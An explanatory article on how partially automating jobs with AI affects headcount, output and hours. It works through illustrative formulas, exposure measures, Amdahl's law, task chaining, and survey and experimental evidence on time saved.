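# Partial task automation: how automating most of a job changes employment and output

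## Jobs, tasks and the claim about automating 90 percent of a job

Partial task automation is the use of machines for some of the tasks in a job while people do the rest. It can improve the work that people still do, reduce the number of people doing it, or let the same people produce much more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the hopeful case at a company event on financial services in New York on 5 May 2026. He said that if you automate 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth grows to fill people's whole day and makes them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that Amodei was recalling arguments by two economists, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

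The remark surprised people because Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He had already used the same numbers to describe farming in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Once threshing machines and seed drills did most of the work, farmers could do ten times more of what was left and produce ten times as much. He wrote that he would bet against AI following that course, partly because he expects it to go on to fill the gaps that earlier machines left to people.

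If a piece of work needs a tenth of the human time it used to, each hour of human time yields ten times as much of it. This does not determine how many hours people will work in total. For example, an invented law firm has 100 lawyers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each case takes 200 hours, so the firm handles 1,000 cases a year. Software then takes over 90 percent of the work on each case, leaving 20 hours of human work.

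The firm could keep all 100 lawyers and its 1,000 cases, and let the lawyers spend 200 hours per case on the parts that used to get 20, such as understanding the client and testing a strategy. It could handle the same cases with ten lawyers, or keep all 100 and take on 10,000 cases. A mixture seems far more likely (few clients would pay for ten times the attention). If the lawyers double the time they give to the remaining work, to 40 hours a case, and the firm finds 3,000 cases a year, it needs 120,000 hours of work, or 60 lawyers.

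| Illustration | Human hours per case | Cases a year | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Better work on the remaining tenth | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A tenth of the staff | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ten times the output | 20 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A mixture | 40 | 3,000 | 60 |

Cases per lawyer rise from 10 to 100 whether the firm dismisses 90 people or finds 9,000 more cases, so "ten times as productive" doesn't show which of the two happened. Amodei acknowledged at the same event that companies can do the same thing with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". Doing more also requires customers for the extra work. A single firm might win 9,000 extra cases from its rivals, but for law firms as a whole, the extra cases have to come from people who previously went without a lawyer or who now hire lawyers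 more often.

Amodei's reason for optimism on this point was the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Use of legal services might also grow as they become cheaper, or it might not. The economist Joshua Gans treats the question as open. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he asks under what conditions the last tenth becomes a better and more productive job, and when the job just becomes smaller and employs fewer people.

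### The terms

Answering that takes a few words that everyday speech uses loosely.

- A task is one activity, such as reading a lease for unusual clauses.
- A job is the set of tasks that one worker does for pay: an associate at a law firm reads leases, drafts letters and meets clients.
- An occupation is all jobs of one kind, for instance all lawyers.
- Exposure is a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could assist or perform. If AI could help with tasks that fill 60 percent of lawyers' hours, a measure based on hours puts their exposure at 60 percent.
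- Headcount (N) is the number of workers employed relative to the number before automation, with hours per worker unchanged. In the mixture above, N is 0.6.
- Output (Q) is the number of units produced relative to before. In the same mixture, Q is 3.
- The price elasticity of demand (e) is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a fee cut of one percent brings in two percent more cases, e is 2.

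Official statistics use nearly the same distinction between jobs and occupations. The ILO (2007), the UN labour agency, defines a job as a set of tasks and duties for one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar.

Exposure describes which tasks a technology could do, though people often misread it as a forecast of job loss. Anthropic's research on labour market impacts counts teachers as less exposed than people who could do their entire job remotely, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. Actual use can fall far short of what is technically possible. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do tasks that make up about 80 percent of US working time. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with human labour on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling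 at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The 0.3 percent covers robots alone, so it does not show that language models are too expensive for office work.

### Employment, hours and wages

Reports on automation often don't distinguish between the number of people employed, the hours they work and what they earn, even though these can move in different directions.

The firm can get the 120,000 hours of legal work in the mixture above from 60 lawyers working 2,000 hours each or from 75 lawyers working 1,600 hours each. The clients see no difference, but employment is a quarter higher in the second arrangement. To avoid this problem, economists often count full-time equivalents. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, for example, divides the total hours worked in an occupation by 2,080, which is 52 weeks of 40 hours. This measure is only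 as accurate as the recorded hours. Gans points out that AI reduces recorded hours in some workplaces, while in others it makes work more intense or lengthens the working day, which payroll records can miss entirely.

When part of a job is automated, wages depend on how much work is left and how many people can do it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) bases its account of AI and work on the value of human expertise, and Gans illustrates the reasoning with an accounting clerk. Suppose software takes over the routine bookkeeping and the clerk keeps the unusual cases and the conversations with clients. The job now requires more skill and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. If a machine instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment can rise while pay falls. These changes may not show up in the total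 wage bill. For example, if headcount falls by 20 percent and hourly pay rises by 25 percent, with hours per worker unchanged, the employer spends the same amount on wages as before.

### Why economists reason about tasks

Machines replace people at particular activities and seldom at everything a worker does. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of this research, gives the example of making a car, which involves designing it, buying the parts, assembling them and welding them. A welding robot can fully replace a person at welding but can't design the car. In Restrepo's model, firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a machine becomes cheaper for a task, people lose that task, which economists call the displacement effect. The product also becomes cheaper to make, which they call the productivity effect, and this can increase demand for the tasks people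 still do. The balance between the two effects varies a great deal. Some machines displace many workers but save their owners very little, and Restrepo and his co-author Daron Acemoglu call these "so-so" technologies. Technology can also create new tasks for people. An economist who looked only at whole jobs would have trouble separating these effects, since they can all occur within a job whose title never changes.

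The effect of automation also depends on how many of a worker's tasks the machine does, because workers can move the time they save only to the tasks that remain. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators and sharply reduced demand for them, with a tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists. The economists move the time they save to research or teaching, so losing the one task does much less harm to demand for their labour and may even increase it.

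Bessen warns that conclusions about tasks do not carry over directly to occupations, because firms hire people to do a set of related tasks together. Learning an occupation takes a large investment, so it would be wasteful to train someone as an accountant and then have them do only one task. Subtracting the hours spent on exposed tasks from total employment therefore gives a wrong estimate of future employment, since it assumes that the remaining work and the amount customers buy stay the same.

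### How rarely machines have replaced a whole occupation

The best-known evidence that partial automation is the usual case comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law. He traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Many had disappeared. Boardinghouse keepers went because people stopped wanting the service, and telegraph operators went because their technology became obsolete. Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. (*Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, a shorter article by Bessen, reports the same finding with the more familiar figure of 270.) Machines took over a great deal of work in those sixty years, but they almost always automated only part of an occupation.

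This finding is only about whole occupations disappearing, so it offers little reassurance. An occupation can lose most of its workers and still count as surviving. Bessen mentions typesetters, whose numbers fell once graphic designers could lay out pages on their own computers. The finding also separates automation from obsolescence, a distinction that matters little to a telegraph operator who lost a job. And the count stops in 2010, long before software could draft a contract or write a program. Bessen accepted that new AI might one day automate entire jobs, though in 2016 he thought it unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future.

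Bessen had some reason for doubt. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, together with a group of machine learning specialists, judged 37 occupations to be fully automatable with existing technology, including accountants and bank loan officers. Three years later, Bessen observed that none of them had been fully automated.

Automating most of a job affects employment very differently from automating all of it. According to Bessen, machines automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. With only 2 percent of the labour left in each yard, a weaver could produce fifty times as much in an hour, so if hours per weaver stayed the same, sales must have grown more than fiftyfold as cloth became cheaper. If machines had automated the last 2 percent as well, no weavers would have been needed,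 however much cloth was sold.

AI had not brought most occupations to that point by the middle of 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that the company's AI model, Claude, did not handle all the tasks of any job in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this as part of McCrory's explanation for why unemployment had not visibly risen. The finding covers one company's model at one moment, and the models are improving quickly.

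People disagree about how much work AI will be able to do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US workers and Anthropic's own staff how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff know the technology better, but their jobs are unusual, so their answers may be a poor guide to what a nurse or a plumber should expect. Still, Amodei's 90 percent is no longer a far-fetched starting assumption for many office jobs.

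### The questions in order

To get from a figure like that to a headcount and an output, one has to answer the following questions.

1. How much human time does each unit of output still need, once we include the time people spend instructing and checking the machine?
2. How much of the saved time do workers put back into the remaining tasks, and how much better does the result become?
3. How large a part of the product's cost was the labour in this job, and how much of the saving do sellers pass on to buyers?
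4. How much more do people buy when the price falls or the quality rises?
5. Do employers keep the remaining tasks together in one job, and who has the skills to do them?
6. What happens to employment and pay if machines take over the remaining tasks too?
7. Where do the displaced workers go, and what do buyers do with the money they save?

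## The basic calculation: time per unit, units sold and headcount

The number of people in a job depends on how much human time each unit of output takes and how many units customers buy. For example, a hypothetical claims office has 100 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. Together they handle 10,000 cases a year, so each case takes 20 hours. Software then takes over most of the work, cutting the human time per case to 8 hours. If the office now handles 15,000 cases a year, it needs 120,000 hours of work, or 60 people.

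Expressing each figure relative to its old value makes different jobs easier to compare. In the office, the number of cases rose to 1.5 times its old level and the human time per case fell to 0.4 times. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, the new headcount relative to the old one:

**N = Q × h**

N is headcount, Q is output and h is human time per unit, each relative to its value before automation. Hours per worker stay the same. Human time per unit has four parts:

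**h = 1 − s + v + r**

- The 1 is the time a unit took before automation, which was 20 hours in the office.
- The automated share, s, is the share of that time that machines now replace. If s is 0.9, machines replace 18 of the 20 hours. People keep the remaining tasks, such as phoning the claimant and deciding disputed claims, which used to take 2 hours.
- Checking time, v, is the time people spend instructing the machine and checking and correcting its work. Two hours of this per case makes v 0.1.
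- Extra attention, r, is saved time that workers put back into the remaining tasks of the same case. Four more hours for phone calls and disputed claims makes r 0.2.

With these numbers, h is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives the 8 hours per case above. The variable s is a share of time, not of tasks, so a machine can take over nine of a job's ten tasks and still save little time if the tenth used to fill most of the day.

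Human time per unit can also rise above 1. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, reported in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, roughly one in six of the tasks people did with AI took longer than before. Epoch AI suggests that working with the AI may itself take the extra time, or that people may be doing more of the task or doing it better. An employer would want to know which, since an hour lost to checking (v) costs as much in wages as an hour spent on better work (r).

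### One office, several outcomes

Suppose s is 0.9 and nobody spends time on checking or extra attention. Then h is 0.1. The office needs 10 people if it still handles 10,000 cases, and all 100 if it handles 100,000.

The office could also keep its 100 people and 10,000 cases and spend all the saved time on those cases. Then r is 0.9 and h is 1. Each case still takes 20 hours, but staff now spend all 20 on phone calls and disputed claims, ten times as long as before.

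In the mixed case, with h at 0.4, the office needs 40 people for the same 10,000 cases. Employment stays the same if cases rise to 25,000, which is 2.5 times the original number, and falls if they rise by less.

| Illustration | h | Cases a year (output) | People | Cases per worker | Quality: hours on the remaining tasks of each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
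| Same cases, no extra attention | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Ten times the cases | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |
| All saved time put back | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Mixed, same cases | 0.4 | 10,000 | 40 | 250 | 6 |
| Mixed, 2.5 times the cases | 0.4 | 25,000 | 100 | 250 | 6 |
| Mixed, four times the cases | 0.4 | 40,000 | 160 | 250 | 6 |
| Mixed, a fifth fewer cases | 0.4 | 8,000 | 32 | 250 | 6 |

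Hours are only a rough measure of quality. The last column assumes that the machine does its part as well as people did, and the twentieth hour spent on a claim surely improves the work less than the third.

Employment stays the same when Q equals 1/h, which is 2.5 times the old output at h = 0.4 and ten times at h = 0.1. When machines do most of the work, small changes in s or v can change headcount a lot. With 10,000 cases and no checking or extra attention, raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the staff from 10 to 5. Leaving s at 0.9 but adding 2 hours of checking per case doubles the staff to 20. Errors of five or ten percentage points in s or v would matter much less for a job that is 20 percent automated.

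Growth also creates fewer jobs than it did before automation. In the mixed case, 1,000 extra cases require four new hires instead of ten.

Output can also fall, for instance when claimants start using AI to do work they used to pay the office to do. In the last row of the table, the office handles a fifth fewer cases and needs 32 people. Most of the job loss comes from the fall in time per case, since the office would have needed only 40 people even if it had kept every customer.

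### What is accounting and what is theory

N = Q × h is true by definition, so any two of the numbers determine the third, whatever one believes about AI or markets. Official statistics use the same relation. In *What can labor productivity tell us about the U.S. economy?* (2014), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as inflation-adjusted output per hour of labour, which is the inverse of human time per unit.

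Between 1998 and 2013, US businesses increased their output by 42 percent while total hours of work stayed at about 194 billion a year. Q was therefore 1.42, and h was 1/1.42, or about 0.70. The average unit of output took about 30 percent less human time, and growth in sales offset this reduction. The population grew by more than 40 million in those years, so hours of work per person fell. More skilled workers and less waste also raise output per hour, so the 30 percent does not measure the effect of automation alone.

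During and just after the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, hours worked fell much more than output. From the last quarter of 2008 to the last quarter of 2009, output fell by about 0.6 percent and hours by about 6 percent. Productivity therefore rose by 5.6 percent, the fastest four-quarter rise in more than 35 years, while unemployment approached 10 percent.

Statisticians often subtract growth rates instead of dividing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, output grew at an annualized rate of 1.7 percent, hours at 0.3 percent and productivity at 1.4 percent. Subtraction works for changes this small but fails for the ones Amodei discusses. If output stays the same and hours fall by 60 percent, subtraction gives a productivity gain of 60 percent, but the true gain is 150 percent.

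Economists' theories differ on what changes Q and h. For example, Restrepo's displacement effect lowers h, and the productivity effect raises Q. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a model by Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a worker spreads a fixed number of hours over the remaining tasks. This amounts to assuming that r equals s and that checking takes no time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) instead separates carrying out a task from evaluating the result. For a given output, more capable AI reduces the need for people to carry out tasks, but growth in output and in evaluation work can offset this.

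These theories are hard to test with employment figures alone. Suppose headcount in an occupation falls to 0.8 of its old level. This could mean that h is 0.8 and output hasn't changed, or that h is 0.4 and output has doubled. In the second case, machines have taken over much of the work, but demand from new customers has offset most of the job losses. *Execution and Evaluation* therefore treats its employment estimates as net changes, which include any effect of higher output.

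### Two common misreadings

People often take "90 percent automated" to mean "90 percent fewer jobs". Amodei ran into this after predicting in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code within three to six months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. But people had thought he meant that 90 percent of software engineers would no longer be needed, and "Those things are worlds apart." (He does expect demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent eventually, after AI has gone well beyond writing the code.)

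A share of lines differs from a share of working time because engineers also test features, set up computing systems and write memos. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of their time and AI saves 90 percent of that. Then s is only 0.36. With no time added for checking or extra attention, a company with 100 engineers would need 64 to produce the same software.

Even when s really is 0.9, employment falls by exactly 90 percent only for some values of the other numbers, for example when output is unchanged and there is no checking or extra attention. In the mixed case with unchanged output, it falls by 60 percent. It can also fall by more than 90 percent. If h is 0.1 and the office loses a fifth of its cases, 8 of the original 100 people remain.

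A tenfold rise in productivity is compatible with any level of output, so it is also a misreading to take "ten times as productive" to mean "ten times the output". Output per worker is Q/N, and since N is Q × h, this equals 1/h, whatever the amount sold. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten each. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm dismisses nine workers and makes as many calculators as before.

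Productivity figures can also understate what the software achieves. When the claims office puts all the saved time back into the same cases, it still handles 100 cases per worker. A manager who counted only cases would conclude that the software had achieved nothing. The manager could instead adjust output for quality. If claimants thought each of these cases was worth two of the old ones, Q would be 2 and h would be 0.5, and the office would still employ 100 people. The formula works with either way of counting, provided Q and h use the same one.

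### Shorter working hours

Workers can also take some of the saved time off. If H is the hours each person works relative to before, the formula becomes N × H = Q × h.

In the mixed case, 10,000 cases take 80,000 hours, enough work for 40 people full time or 50 people on roughly a four-day week. Keeping all 100 people would mean 800 hours each, or about two days a week. A four-day week also makes it easier to avoid job losses when demand grows, because 100 people would need only 20,000 cases to fill their hours, compared with 25,000 if they worked full time.

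The difficulty is pay. If 100 people work two days a week for their old salaries, labour costs the office the same per case as before, and the office also has to pay for the software. If the office pays them by the hour at the old rate, they lose 60 percent of their income.

When US employers needed less labour after 2007, they mostly cut jobs rather than weekly hours. By the third quarter of 2009, total hours were 10 percent below their level at the end of 2006. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits this into a 7.5 percent fall in employment and a 2.8 percent fall in average weekly hours. Employers needed less labour because demand was weak, so they might act differently when the reason is a machine that raises their profits.

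So far, few people seem to have used AI to work less. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. By their own estimates, chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working hours. Of those who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks and about 30 percent spent more time on the same tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Official records showed no difference in hours between users and non-users, and the comparison was precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent.

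The survey answers don't show whether people used the saved time to give each case more attention or to handle more cases, since the "other tasks" might belong to the same case or to a new one. The answers are also weak evidence about what people would do with much larger savings, because three percent of an eight-hour day is about 15 minutes, which is hard to turn into a day off.

Fortune (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which employees took on a wider range of tasks and used natural pauses in their work to write more AI prompts. If employers don't record that time, output per recorded hour rises faster than output per hour actually worked, and h looks lower than it is.

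## Measuring the automated share and the gain in output per hour

The automated share, s, is the fraction of a job's original working time that software takes over, and most published figures for how much of a job AI can do don't measure it. Suppose the job description at the invented claims office lists ten tasks, and software takes over six of them, which used to fill 18 of the 20 hours per case. The software has then taken over 60 percent of the listed tasks but 90 percent of the working time, so the formula for headcount should use 90 percent. A researcher might instead count the tasks that AI could speed up a lot. If there are eight, because AI can also prepare phone calls and summarize disputed claims, the job gets an exposure score of 80 percent, although s is still 90 percent.

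Researchers often count tasks because good lists of them exist. O\*NET covers about a thousand US occupations, with roughly 19 tasks each. It rates each task's importance but doesn't record the hours spent on it, so researchers who want to measure shares of working time have to ask workers how long tasks take or make an assumption.

### What exposure scores measure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, published the best-known exposure scores. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 each sorted tasks into three groups:

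- E0: AI would save little time or lower the quality.
- E1: A language model alone could halve the time.
- E2: Halving the time would take extra software built on the model.

An occupation's main score is its share of E1 tasks plus half its share of E2 tasks. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations that scored at least 10 percent, and 19 percent were in ones that scored over 50 percent. Much of this exposure depended on software that developers had yet to build. Language models alone could halve the time needed for only about 15 percent of tasks, and counting every E2 task in full raised that share to around half. The raters judged the models of early 2023, so they would surely put more tasks in E1 today.

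Even an up-to-date score would not measure s. If a language model alone could halve the time for every task in a job, the job would score 100 percent, but the same work would still take half the old hours, so output per hour would only double. If AI could save 40 percent of the time on every task, the job would score zero, although output per hour would rise by two-thirds.

The scores also ignore how long tasks take. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others, regardless of how many hours they take. They acknowledge some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, presumably because a barber's listed tasks include bookings and records as well as haircuts. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, and their labels matched GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time. The scores don't distinguish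 between helping workers and replacing them, and they don't predict when employers will adopt the technology.

Imas gives a recent example of people misreading such scores. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ranked occupations by exposure in a weekend project. Many people shared the ranking as a forecast of job losses, but the scores were a language model's quick ratings of how digital each job is.

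### From time saved to output per hour

Output per hour relative to before is 1/h. If workers put none of the saved time back into the same cases, r is 0 and this becomes:

**output per hour = 1 / (1 − s + v)**

| Illustration: automated share (s) | Output per hour, no checking time | Output per hour, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5 times |
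| 0.99 | 100 times | 9 times |

If the true automated share is 80 percent and an analyst estimates 90, the analyst will forecast a tenfold gain in output per hour instead of a fivefold one, assuming no time is spent checking the machine's work. Yet a machine that does 90 percent of the work does only an eighth more than one that does 80 percent. An exposure score can easily differ from s by ten points, and an error of that size distorts the forecast more when s is high, so the score is least useful for the jobs that AI changes most.

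Time spent instructing and checking the machine also limits the gain. If this takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, output per hour can't rise more than tenfold, even when the machine does everything else. At s = 0.99, instructing and checking take ten times as long as the remaining tasks. Halving that time would raise output per hour from about 9 to about 17 times its old level, while automating the last 1 percent would raise it only to 10 times.

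### When the job is one stage of a longer process

Customers may notice little of a tenfold gain if the job is only part of the work between order and delivery. If delivery takes ten days and the job takes four of them, making the job ten times faster cuts those four days to 0.4. Delivery then takes 6.4 days, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the job took no time, delivery would still take six days.

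The gain from automating part of a job follows Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he pointed out that the parts of a program that can't use extra processors limit the gain from adding them. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/k) times as fast.

Dubach (2026) applies the law to software development, where writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of the process. If programmers write code twice as fast, the formula gives a gain of 14 to 21 percent for the whole process (Dubach gives 15 to 25 percent). Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 33 to 54 percent.

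Amdahl's law describes how long one order takes, but the number of orders a business can complete depends on its bottleneck, the stage that limits output however much the others improve. Say the claims office handles 200 cases a week, and each needs a report from an outside doctor. The doctors can write at most 200 reports a week. If software makes the office staff five times as productive, they could prepare 1,000 cases a week, but the office would still close only 200 and would need only 20 of its 100 staff to do it. To close more cases, it would need more doctors or faster ones.

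Something similar may be happening in software. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, more code exists than ever, but less of it reaches the products customers use. Automated systems have to assemble and test the code before release, and the share of these attempts that succeed has fallen to 70.8 percent, the lowest in five years.

### Why firms often stop at partial automation

Output per hour climbs steeply as s approaches 1, but a firm's wage savings grow only in proportion to the hours people no longer work. Going from 80 to 90 percent automation saves a tenth of the original wage bill, the same as going from 10 to 20 percent. If the later step costs far more, the firm may do better to stop and let people handle the rest.

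Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated these costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They trained an image classifier in 80 set-ups that varied the amount of data, the model size and the number of categories. They converted accuracy into working time by assuming that the time people need is proportional to the uncertainty the machine leaves. For example, software might narrow the possible findings on an X-ray to a few, and a radiologist would choose among them.

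For a task with two categories, such as "defective" and "not defective", a small system saved 80 percent of the human time. A system with four times the data and 100 times the training computation saved 91 percent. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase in data and computation raised the saving from 35 to 75 percent, a gain of 40 percentage points instead of 11. The returns diminish later on complex tasks than on simple ones.

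Li and colleagues applied these costs to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. If each firm has to develop its own systems, firms can profitably automate only 10.8 percent of this work, measured by labour cost, with 8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation. For most of the rest, the fixed cost of building a system is larger than the wages it would save.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this much less when firms share systems. If one system served everybody in the country who does the same task, full automation would be cost-effective for 95.8 percent of the work. Language models seem closer to this shared case, because a few companies already sell access to them at a price per use. A firm may still have to adapt a model to its own work,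 which brings back some of the fixed cost. Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to hold for language models, but they tested it only on computer vision.

Task complexity affects how much work AI would take over even when firms share a system. With one system per industry group, Li and colleagues estimate that AI would take over 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on two visual tasks, but AI would take over only about 6 percent, all through partial automation. A system for zoologists has to distinguish more than 250 categories, compared with a handful for a screening system.

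### Why it helps if AI-suited steps are next to each other

Two jobs with the same share of AI-suited work can also differ in how much checking they need. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A worker who gives AI a single step instructs it, checks the result and tries again if the result is wrong. When AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the worker checks only the final result. This means fewer checks, but every step has to go right in the same attempt.

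In one of their examples, a job has four steps. If we treat their units of time as minutes, the figures are as follows:

- Two steps suit AI. Each takes a person 8 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 6 minutes to instruct and check, and 70 percent of attempts succeed, so the step takes 8.6 minutes on average.
- Two steps don't suit AI. Each takes 6 minutes by hand. With AI, an attempt takes 3.5 minutes but only 30 percent succeed, so the step takes 11.7 minutes on average.

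All four steps take 28 minutes by hand. If the two steps suited to AI alternate with the two that aren't, AI isn't worth using. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do both before the worker checks anything. It completes both successfully in 49 percent of attempts, so the worker spends an average of 12.2 minutes on them instead of 16, and the whole job takes about 24 minutes.

Handing over the two suitable steps makes the automated share, s, about 0.57 in either order. If the order requires a separate check for each step, v is 0.61 and human time per unit rises to 1.04. If the order allows a single check, v is 0.44 and human time per unit falls to 0.87.

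A chain can save time even when it includes a step that AI does badly. In another of their examples, AI almost always succeeds at a step that takes a person 25 minutes, usually fails at the next, which takes a person 6 minutes, and nearly always succeeds at a third. Doing the first two by hand and using AI for the third takes the worker 35 minutes. Giving AI all three takes under 16 minutes on average, even though about three in four attempts fail, because the worker spends only 4 minutes checking each attempt.

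These results depend on the assumption that a longer chain takes no longer to check. That might be true of a computer program with good tests, but a wrong number from an early step could be hard to spot in a finished report. Demirer and colleagues note that the advantage remains if each added step makes checking only slightly longer. Some programmers already accept this risk. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes Gas Town, a system that runs many coding agents quickly but with little precision. Its users don't intend to read the code line by line.

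In the model, savings can also come in jumps. Small improvements in AI may change little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then several checks disappear at once. Estimates of s and v from one year may therefore predict the next year's values poorly, even if AI improves steadily.

To look for chains in real work, Demirer and colleagues used data on the O\*NET tasks for which people use Claude. AI performed 13 percent of the tasks, although 44 percent were exposed to it. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to supply it. They also studied 525 groups of business activities, in procurement and other areas, for which practitioners had documented the order.

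In both datasets, the steps AI performed were next to each other more often than expected by chance. AI was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it performed the one just before or after, even in comparisons within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. But chains of AI-performed steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. Business processes whose AI-suited steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of their steps, but there was no clear relationship across occupations. These correlations describe where people use AI and don't measure how much time a chain saves.

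### How much time AI has saved so far

Surveys of whole workforces find small time savings. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and asked how AI had changed the time they needed for tasks. Workers who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8 percent of their working time on average, close to the 3 percent in the Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20 percent. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest average saving, at 11.8 percent. Some tasks took longer, mainly physical coordination and handling customers' complaints.

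Workers who saved more time didn't report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours. That conclusion fits poorly with the Danish survey, in which few workers took more breaks or leisure. It also seems too strong for their own data, since leisure's share of time at work rose by only 1.3 percentage points, well under half of the time saved.

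People may also misjudge how much time they save, so experiments are valuable. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reports two experiments with experienced open-source software developers. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

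METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The interval runs from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the new ones.

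METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the experiment didn't measure that 90 percent saving in time. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording their time.

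A reanalysis of the data can only partly correct for this, because the data don't include the tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

More recent self-reports are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work were lower, at a factor of 1.4 to 2. For March 2025, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value, although METR's experiment was measuring a slowdown at about that time. The experiment had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious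 about self-reports. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The table converts these results into human time per unit, assuming that the amount of work stayed the same. The last column divides 1 by that figure.

| Evidence | Period | What it covers | Human time relative to before | Implied output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
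| Humlum and Vestergaard, survey | Late 2024 | All working hours of AI users | 0.97 | 1.03 times |
| Suh and Oh, survey | Mid-2025 | All working hours of AI users | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| METR, first experiment | Early 2025 | Selected software tasks | 1.19 | 0.84 times |
| METR, second experiment, returning developers | From August 2025 | Selected software tasks | 0.82 | 1.22 times |
| METR, second experiment, new developers | From August 2025 | Selected software tasks | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
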